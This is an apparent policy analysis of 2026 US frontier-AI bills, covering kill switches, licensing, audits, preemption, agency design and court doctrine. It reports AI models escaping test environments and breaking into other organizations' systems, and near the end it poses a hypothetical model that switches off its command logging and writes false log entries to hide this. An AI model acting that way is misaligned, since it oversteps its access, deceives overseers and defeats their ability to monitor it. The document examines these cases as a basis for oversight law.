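The state laws use revenue alone to identify large developers, so a company that has raised billions from investors but sells little can avoid their heaviest duties. The federal spending test would include many such companies. The federal fines would also apply to every frontier developer, while California's apply only to large ones.

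An ordinary auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. An independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, would judge whether the framework and the developer's precautions were good enough, including for models used only internally. It would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any weakness, and the organization would then have seven days to judge whether those steps were adequate. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

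This goes further than the California law, which lets each developer set its own standard. But under the federal standard, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. For example, an auditor might expect a model to save 2,000 lives through medical research and see a 1 percent chance that it will help someone kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model could pass. NIST's voluntary framework advises developers to stop when catastrophic risks are present, whatever the benefits.

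The licensed organizations would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, including those their ordinary mistakes contributed to, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organization's license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The possibility of losing a license would give the organizations a reason to be careful.

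### Two ways to stop a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, renewable only on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

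The bill does not make clear how soon the harm must be. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a possibility of harm. Read literally, the definition would cover a risk that exists today even if the disaster were years away. A court might reject that reading, but it could allow an order after an escape like the one in July if the Secretary showed that the model might next attack a hospital system or a power grid.

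Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran took a second approach in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, introduced the same day. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training computation cost more than $100 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 had used the same training cost figure and also required a shutdown capability.

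A House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Reuters describes loss of control under the bill as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. An unintended action would therefore have to be risky to count, but it would not have to injure anyone. A company without a working kill switch could be fined $2 million a day, and one that defied a shutdown order, $20 million.

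Lieu presented the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the June export controls. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), his office argued that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" because it had nothing better. Lieu later wrote that emergencies are "the wrong time to invent procedure", and that officials should restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. The July break-in did not prompt the bill, since a House text has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure.

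A shutdown switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Tom's Hardware describes the bill's shutdown orders as applying to deployed models, but the OpenAI models in the July case were in an internal test, and one was unreleased. In a case like that, the bill's requirement to report incidents and preserve records of them might be more useful.

The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar any other federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless another law expressly referred to section 8. If Congress enacted both as introduced, a Homeland Security shutdown order could be unenforceable in the most serious emergencies. The order would be more likely to be enforceable after a smaller incident, such as one that killed ten people.

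### Enforcement, preemption and burden

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. Its president, Brad Carson, questioned whether companies with a strong incentive to release should weigh the costs and benefits themselves. In June, Rep. Lori Trahan's office had responded to doubts about enforcement by pointing out that state attorneys general could receive the companies' reports and sue, so the public would not depend on the federal government alone. The July bill kept that arrangement and added emergency orders, which Carson welcomed, but it still left the initial release decision to the developer.

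Preemption drew more criticism. It would take effect immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the licensed audits would start only after the Under Secretary approved an auditor. California's law has required frameworks since January 2026. For many months, companies could therefore have fewer enforceable duties than before Congress acted.

Carson also warned that loose drafting could displace laws that protect patients and consumers. The text gives some support for this, because the provision on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit them to catastrophic ones. It might displace a state rule requiring developers to report dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, although states could still protect minors and regulate the hospitals and other businesses that use AI.

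The sponsors argued that their bill would make the best state laws national and displace only laws on the subjects it covered. In June they had also defended preemption on the grounds that it would expire after three years, forcing Congress to revisit the subject. The July bill is narrower but has no expiry date, so that defense no longer applies. It also drops the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. A member of the public could still report an incident confidentially, but an employee who did so would have no protection under the bill against being fired.

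Opponents of regulation worried about the burden on industry. The new Under Secretary, who would write binding rules, is close to what the White House had asked Congress in March not to create. The sponsors replied that private auditors could adapt faster than a federal regulator, and that the heaviest duties would fall on the richest companies. Their bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This protects small developers but works against the bill's purpose. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps halving about every eight months, as researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a model as capable as today's frontier models could fall below the computation threshold within a few years, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

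In August Lieu urged Congress to pass the kill switch bill by the end of the year, citing further break-ins by AI agents. Suhas Subramanyam, who had signed on to the June draft, asked for containment language in the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors revised that autumn. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have required a developer to report a model's escape within 72 hours, but it set no specific standard for the environment meant to contain the model.

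## Licensing, oversight of laboratories and limits on the pace of AI, September to December 2026

The Romney bill of 2024 placed the government's check at a model's release. That suited the danger its sponsors had in mind, because a terrorist or hostile state usually cannot use an unreleased model. But a check at release comes too late for a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

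By December, members of Congress were proposing to put government evaluators inside AI companies and to limit how fast a model's abilities may grow. Two earlier measures had addressed companies' internal use of models without placing officials inside laboratories. California's SB 53 already required large developers to assess the risks of models they use internally, and July's FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Department restrict such use in an emergency.

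### The September appeals

Early in September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, had signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

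Several members of Congress responded within days. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their 2025 testing bill, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, both Democrats, led a bipartisan push for immediate action, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

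On September 16, ARI and 19 other organizations asked Senate leaders for independent evaluations of models before both internal and external deployment. A company deploys a model internally when it uses the model for its own projects, such as writing code for the next model. The organizations complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Many of these groups had long campaigned for AI safety rules, but Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, signed too.

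The danger they described differed from the one behind the June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces that order to Anthropic's Mythos, which alarmed officials because attackers might use such a model. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the center quotes, classifies loss of control as a malfunction rather than misuse.

The appeals did not produce a quick vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

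### The "super intelligence" order and the SI Force

The White House responded on September 29 with an executive order and an accord with industry. The order made agencies replace "AI" with "super intelligence". That day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

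The order led to a White House task force called the SI Force. By early December, the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Outside audits were a main feature of the FRONTIER Act and of Illinois's frontier law, many of whose duties begin only in 2028. The administration had opposed state regulation of AI development all year, yet it was now asking for one of the strictest requirements any state had enacted, and on an earlier schedule.

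No federal audit statute backs the deadline. Congress has never defined who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, what the auditor must be able to see, or what happens after a bad report. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a friendly firm with a narrow assignment. The SI Force could object, but it would be enforcing its own expectations, which a later President could drop.

### Why a voluntary review can work as a license

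Executive Order 14409, the June order, offered developers a voluntary review of new models and ruled out using it to create a mandatory license. The administration has not published the resulting framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the framework a de facto licensing system, one in which no law requires a company to get permission but the company cannot safely go ahead without it.

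The label is plausible given what happened in June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and the company had to suspend them for everyone. Any developer considering refusing a voluntary review now knows that the government could do the same to its products. In September, President Trump posted that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, concludes that the White House ultimately decides on releases through executive orders and export control directives.

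Conner's open questions are which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question could matter to Britain's AI institute, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside its American counterpart in 2024. Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But they could answer all three questions without revealing the tests.

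Members of both parties accepted the testing but objected to its informality. Hawley was glad the administration was testing but wanted "a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trahan wanted the work done in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus". In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for safety standards and independent tests. They wanted agencies to test for "sandbox evasion", in which a model escapes a closed test environment, according to Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026).

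### Three bills for the next Congress

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. The same day, Beyer, Democrat Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and they released a discussion draft in early December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

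| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Dangers named | In the July version: weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | In Schiff's September essay: developers losing control of agents | Models that break out of tests and hack other companies; threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security |
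| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developer needs approval | Model must meet government standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes, by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

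Schiff's news release presents the MONITOR Act as oversight of the "most dangerous" AI development. But the bill's central requirement applies when an AI system is released, as in the Senate licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024. Hashim and colleagues see it as turning the administration's current practice into law.

A license and a power to block differ mainly in what happens when the regulator does nothing. If the new office had too few experts and fell six months behind, finished models would have to wait under the MONITOR Act, and companies would complain to Congress until the office hired more staff. Under a bill that only lets the office block a model, the same models would go on sale unexamined, and no group with lobbyists would have reason to object. This matters because Third Way considers the budget of CAISI, the existing testing center, too small for systematic assessment. A license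 is safer if the office is weak, but worse for the public if the delayed models are harmless and useful.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. Private verifiers can pay well enough to attract experts, and several could work at once. But developers would be their customers, so a bill that relies on them has to protect their independence, for example through licensing. Government evaluators do not depend on developers for their income, but they would need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and the government would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to recruit them.

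The SAFE AI Act fits the July incident best. Its outside evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, OpenAI would presumably have owed Hugging Face compensation for the break-in even though no person at OpenAI intended it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". In their announcement, the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but they do not mention discrimination.

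All three bills leave stronger state laws in place, reversing the position of the July FRONTIER Act and the September Senate draft. Jacobs called the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wanted Utah to be able to write its own safeguards. Trahan's reversal left her revised bill without the formal sponsorship of Republican Jay Obernolte, who led the original with her, though the two were still talking.

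### Limits on how fast AI may improve

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with the speed of AI development, according to Hashim and colleagues. It focuses on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. A model could add to this danger without leaving its developer's computers or disobeying anyone, if progress outruns people's ability to check each new model.

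The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI only to track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. The SAFE AI draft goes further. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

Under a limit on capabilities, a developer might agree that the length of programming tasks its best model can reliably do will no more than double within a year. If that model can do tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and the next one can do forty-hour tasks after six months, the developer has broken the limit. But nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists, so the developer would discover the breach only after building the model.

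A limit on inputs, such as computing power or the number of AI agents doing research, can take effect beforehand, but inputs are an imperfect guide to results. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If that continues, a developer that held its computation constant for two years would still gain as much as if its computation had grown eightfold. AI that does research well should make the gain larger. CAISI would therefore probably need limits on both inputs and results.

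The rule on human oversight applies to the research itself, and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Much would depend on how CAISI defines "meaningful". If one engineer approves 10,000 changes that AI agents propose in an eight-hour day, the engineer has less than three seconds for each, so the agents are making the decisions even though a person is involved. CAISI would have to specify how much time, information and authority an overseer needs. Strict requirements would slow the research, which is part of the rule's purpose.

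The draft gives CAISI the power to set these limits, but the center might not use it. Its 2025 aims include American dominance of standards and resistance to "burdensome" regulation, so a director who took those aims seriously would have reason not to set the limits.

### The eighteen-month delay

The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the President signed it on March 31, 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of it until the end of September 2028.

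This is quick by the usual standards of regulation. NIST had two years to write its voluntary risk framework, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have allowed four years before its rules applied to anyone. The new evaluators also could not start work until the government had hired them and decided what to test for.

But the act is partly about a process that may take less than 18 months. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027 (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). If Clark is right, companies could automate research before the limits on automated research begin. The emergency power would cover part of the gap, but to use it the Secretary would have to learn of a danger inside a company before there were any government evaluators there to find it. One remedy would be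 to bring forward the duties that need little preparation, such as incident reports, and leave the standards for later.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim, whose newsletter favors stronger regulation, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and arguably weaker than existing law. The objections concern three parts of the draft.

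The draft would have outside evaluators assess developers for catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act would, but the evaluators could certify themselves, without a license or any official standard. The lawyer Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

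To block a model, the department would first have to persuade a federal court, whereas under the July FRONTIER Act the Secretary could have stopped the model and defended the order at a hearing afterward. The department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide "without deference" to either. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. The department's own case would presumably describe that harm, but the instruction still favors the developer.

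Anthropic's draft would also displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Because of this and the weak federal power, Calvin claims that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

Hashim says the draft has good rules on company security and handles containment failure and automated AI research better than the July FRONTIER Act did. The draft recognized these newer dangers but gave the government little power over them. Anthropic had a reason to prefer judges to officials, because the Commerce Department had restricted its models in June. Requiring a court order protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it also makes it harder for careful officials to stop a reckless company. After the criticism, Anthony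 Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

### The opponents of new regulation

In September, Trump called the fear that AI will take over the world or destroy humanity a "hoax". In the same post he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Anthropic's draft suggests one answer, which is that a company can ask for regulation in general and still propose rules it could easily live with.

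Speaker Johnson thought the companies "can self-police" and could slow down if they wished. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor. More than 1,300 people in the industry had asked for government help in July, which suggests they doubted that their employers could manage it separately.

Johnson's stronger argument was that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead over China. None of the three bills is a moratorium, and the licensing and testing provisions would delay individual models by weeks or months. The argument applies more to the SAFE AI draft's limits on growth, which could slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Supporters of pacing have tended to accept this, and the July statement asked for an international effort. The draft would have to be part of such an effort to work as intended, and no bill can create one without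 other governments.

Other Republicans wanted some regulation but preferred that industry design it. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" and proposed that companies work out how to regulate themselves, after which Congress could write part of the result into law. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a successor to their 2024 accountability bill. Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz was helping and hoped for a markup, but doubted that the parties would agree. These senators wanted to know what companies could tolerate before setting requirements, while ARI and its fellow signatories wanted the government to set them first.

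### Chip controls in the defense bill

The Senate's pending defense bill for fiscal 2027 frames AI in the older way, as a contest with China, and includes controls on chips. These controls bear on Johnson's argument because, if Chinese developers could not get enough advanced chips, American developers could move more slowly without falling behind. The controls also appeal to members who want American companies to move as fast as possible, so they can attract support from people who otherwise disagree about AI policy.

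A separate bill shows how wide that support is. In April, Republicans Jim Banks, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and Democrats Elizabeth Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced S. 4456, which would direct the Commerce Department to require licenses for chip exports. The bill went to the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls (U.S. Senate, 2026). That committee's leaders would normally have to accept any chip provisions in the defense bill. In 2025, negotiators dropped another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the final defense act.

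The politics had shifted since then. In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied having known of any diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17. A smuggling scandal supports tracking chips and punishing dealers more strongly than it supports stopping legal sales.

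Chip controls also require nothing of AI laboratories except that they not be in China. The defense bill's chip provisions are irrelevant if an American model escapes from an American test.

### What January changes

Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027, when all pending bills expire. Trahan and Schiff will have to reintroduce theirs, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have yet to introduce it. They all benefit mainly from Democratic control of the agenda. Cruz has been writing an AI bill with Thune, while Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, has opposed both light-touch regulation and replacing state laws with a weak federal standard.

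Cantwell published six principles for AI law in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that they give the federal government a role in testing. They are meant to address catastrophic risks "and other AI harms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). That wording could cover dangers that the frontier bills omit, possibly including bias. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, wants the new Congress to set AI safety standards and hopes it will also pay more attention to consumer protection, according to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

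In the House, a Democratic Speaker can schedule the votes that Johnson would not. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI, and Ted Lieu has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Hearings will also be easier, because the majority chooses the witnesses and can subpoena companies that decline to explain an incident.

Passing a law will still require Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto it. In November, Beyer, Democrat George Whitesides and Republican Nathaniel Moran started a House caucus on AI safety with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley found that number notable given the White House's opposition, but overriding a veto would take far more Republicans. A bargain with Trump is more likely, and the concession his administration has sought most consistently is the displacement of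 state laws. The sponsors of the three bills have stopped offering that, at least for now, but may have to offer it again.

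## How a bill's wording binds an agency, and how it can be revised

The sponsors of the three frontier bills can change any of the wording before refiling them in January 2027. Once a bill becomes law, changing its text takes another law, so an agency may work for decades under wording that reflects the danger Congress feared when it wrote the bill. Some parts of a statute bind an agency much more strictly than others, and the list of dangers is not always the most binding part.

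### Why first choices last

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policies stay the same for long periods and then change quickly. A policy image is how people commonly understand an issue, including whether they see it as a promise or a threat. A venue is an institution with authority over the issue, such as a committee, agency or court. The image influences which venue takes up the issue, and that venue then hears mostly from people who share the image.

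Their best-known case is American nuclear power. In the 1950s most people associated it with cheap energy and national prestige, and one agency and one congressional committee controlled it. As opponents drew attention to accidents and waste, other committees, state governments and courts took up the subject. Congress broke up the agency in 1974 and abolished the committee soon afterward.

AI fits this pattern fairly well. Framing AI as a race with China brought it to the armed services committees, which wrote most of the federal AI law that passed. In April 2026, Anthropic described how well its Mythos model could find software flaws, and within two months the National Security Agency (NSA) had a role in reviewing commercial models.

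Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in articles of 1987 and 1989 that legislators, who rarely have time to watch an agency, control it through the statute by deciding who gets notice of a decision, what evidence counts and who has to prove what. The groups that won in Congress then keep an advantage inside the agency for years. A drug company, for example, must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as Congress first wrote it, the Environmental Protection Agency generally had to show that a chemical was dangerous before restricting it, and it restricted very few.

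The frontier bills differ in the same way. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before release, while the July FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to justify an emergency order at a hearing.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. In 1998 the political scientist Steven Balla tested it on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors and found that public comment did not lead the agency to favor the doctors Congress had meant to help. An agency's staff and political superiors also influence what it does. They matter most where Congress has written nothing, as when the Commerce Secretary rewrote CAISI's aims by announcement.

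### A committee for AI

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, neither of which handles civil rights or employment law. Adding a rule on biased hiring software would risk referral to further committees, any of which could hold up the bill, so leaving out rules on bias has a procedural advantage as well as a political one.

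The proposed Senate select committee on AI is meant to bring AI issues before one committee. Senate bills on AI now go to Commerce, Judiciary, Armed Services, Banking or another committee, depending on their subject. A single committee could consider a model's hacking ability together with its effects on workers and its use in hiring.

A Senate AI committee's influence would depend on the resolution that created it. The Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, can send bills to the floor. The Special Committee on Aging can hold hearings and publish reports, but it can't send bills to the floor. An AI committee with only those powers might change how senators think about AI, but the older committees would still write the bills.

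The resolution could also reserve seats for members of existing committees, as the Intelligence Committee does for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary. An AI committee with seats for Armed Services and Intelligence members would probably hear mostly about China and cyberattacks, while one with seats for Judiciary and labor committee members would hear more about discrimination and jobs. Chairs whose committees would lose jurisdiction to a new committee have good reason to resist it.

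### The agency, its staff and its money

Sponsors of recent bills have disagreed about which agency should be in charge. Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two from each party, wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The kill switch bill would give new powers to the heads of Homeland Security, Commerce and national intelligence (Nextgov, *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a new federal agency (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

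| Proposal | Who would be in charge | What they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Coons–Britt transparency bill | FTC | Deceptive business practices |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, Commerce, national intelligence | Infrastructure, exports, foreign threats |
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Energy Department | Nuclear weapons and classified research |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | New Under Secretary in Commerce | Nothing yet; the department knows exports and standards |
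| Sanders–Casar bill | New federal agency | Nothing yet |

The FTC could readily punish a company for publishing a false safety report, because it already brings cases about false claims. It would be less prepared to respond to an accurate report about a dangerous model. A new agency would not have to change established practices, but it would start without experts.

A bill's provisions on funding and appointments can matter as much as the duties it assigns. The Romney bill of 2024, S.5616, specified its office's budget and its director's qualifications. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce alone choose the Under Secretary, and it sets no qualifications for the post. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of a registry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the bill, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

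*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an essay on the Great American AI Act, argues that Congress should legislate early mainly because the government cannot build expertise in days or months and so needs to start before an emergency. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a mandatory federal evaluation before release, but under the proposal developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that such a requirement has force only if CAISI has enough staff to keep up with every release.

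### Definitions that travel

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress took most of the wording from a 2019 text of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. President Biden used the definition in his 2023 order on AI, as did President Trump in the January 2025 order that replaced Biden's policy. The FRONTIER Act adopted it in July 2026. That same week, the Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* bill cited the same section of the U.S. Code.

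In November 2023 the OECD revised its own definition of an AI system, replacing "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives", partly because a system may have objectives that nobody spelled out. It also added "content" to the outputs, so the definition fits chatbots better. California used the newer wording in SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act therefore combines California's list of incidents, which includes loss of control, with a definition that assumes people set the objectives. A developer's lawyer could argue that a model pursuing a goal of its own falls outside the bill. A court would probably reject the argument, because people set the objectives in training. But the drafters could have avoided it by using the newer text. Copying a definition does let agencies use one vocabulary, and a ruling on the definition in one statute helps settle its meaning in others.

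Drafters also reuse whole provisions from other legislation. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June 2026 draft of that act includes text from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, an earlier version of which died in 2024. Bullock found parts of the draft's transparency section almost identical to SB 53.

Revising a bill can leave errors in its text. The FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but other sections of the House text refer to them by letter. Read literally, the power to raise the compute threshold applies to a subsection that does not exist. Courts usually overlook such errors, and the sponsors can easily fix this one.

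### Lists, triggers and missing powers

An agency looks for the harms that a bill lists as threats. Khan criticizes OpenAI's June proposal for limiting "safety" to cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan calls this the most consequential framing choice in the document. The choice is defensible because catastrophes would come from the listed threats, but it also spares AI companies the rules that would cost them most in everyday business.

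A bill's trigger determines when the agency may act. S.5616's review applied only before release, so adding loss of control to its five risks would not have let the office stop a company from internally using a model that posed that risk.

A duty can be weaker than it looks if no agency has the power to set standards for it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework but does not let any agency decide how good it must be. Bullock notes that xAI's framework satisfies the law even though it describes the company's precautions only briefly and in general terms. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although few such standards exist for AI. Bullock expects that without an agency to write rules, auditors will compete to please their clients, as they would under Anthropic's draft. The June draft would have let the Commerce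 Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of company reports.

An agency needs longer to revise a binding rule than NIST needs to revise its voluntary framework, because the agency must normally consider public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court.

### What the courts will allow

Before 2024, an agency had more room to reinterpret an outdated statute. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive.

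The Court still lets Congress delegate authority to agencies. If a statute expressly allows an agency to define a term, or uses a flexible word such as "appropriate", judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. The drafter's choice of words therefore matters more than before. S.5616 covered "cyber" risks without defining them or telling the office to define them. An official who wanted the word to cover a model breaking out of its developer's network might have won under *Chevron*, but under *Loper Bright* would have to convince a judge that this was the best reading.

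Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court also looks for clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that the EPA's power to set emission limits for existing power plants did not let the agency push the industry from coal toward cleaner sources. Congress can take years to grant a power that the Court has found lacking. The Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, the Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress granted the power in 2009.

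An official who tried to use an older statute to create a general licensing system for AI would face the same objection. Bullock describes the export powers the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 as potentially questionable in law and not designed for frontier AI. Judges are usually more cautious about overruling the government on national security, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency powers act does not let the President impose tariffs.

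These limits also affect bills that seem adaptable. The June draft gave CAISI broad rulemaking power but left unclear what would happen if a developer ignored its auditor's findings. Bullock thinks CAISI might improvise an answer through rules. Courts have been skeptical of such improvisation, so Bullock would prefer that Congress write the answer.

### One deception under five texts

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses it internally to write software. An engineer asks it to speed up a slow program. The model switches off the tool that records its commands, because recording takes time, and writes false log entries so that the tool appears to be running. Another engineer notices a week later. No data has left the company, and nobody is hurt.

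| Text | Does the event count? | What must the developer do? | What can officials do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Yes, as an incident to manage | Nothing; NIST advises recording and correcting it | Offer advice |
| S.5616 | No | Nothing | Mention the general problem in a study for Congress |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nothing | Test the model for hacking, if the developer offers it |
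| California SB 53 | Only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk | If so, report within 15 days | Read the report; seek a fine if the developer fails to file |
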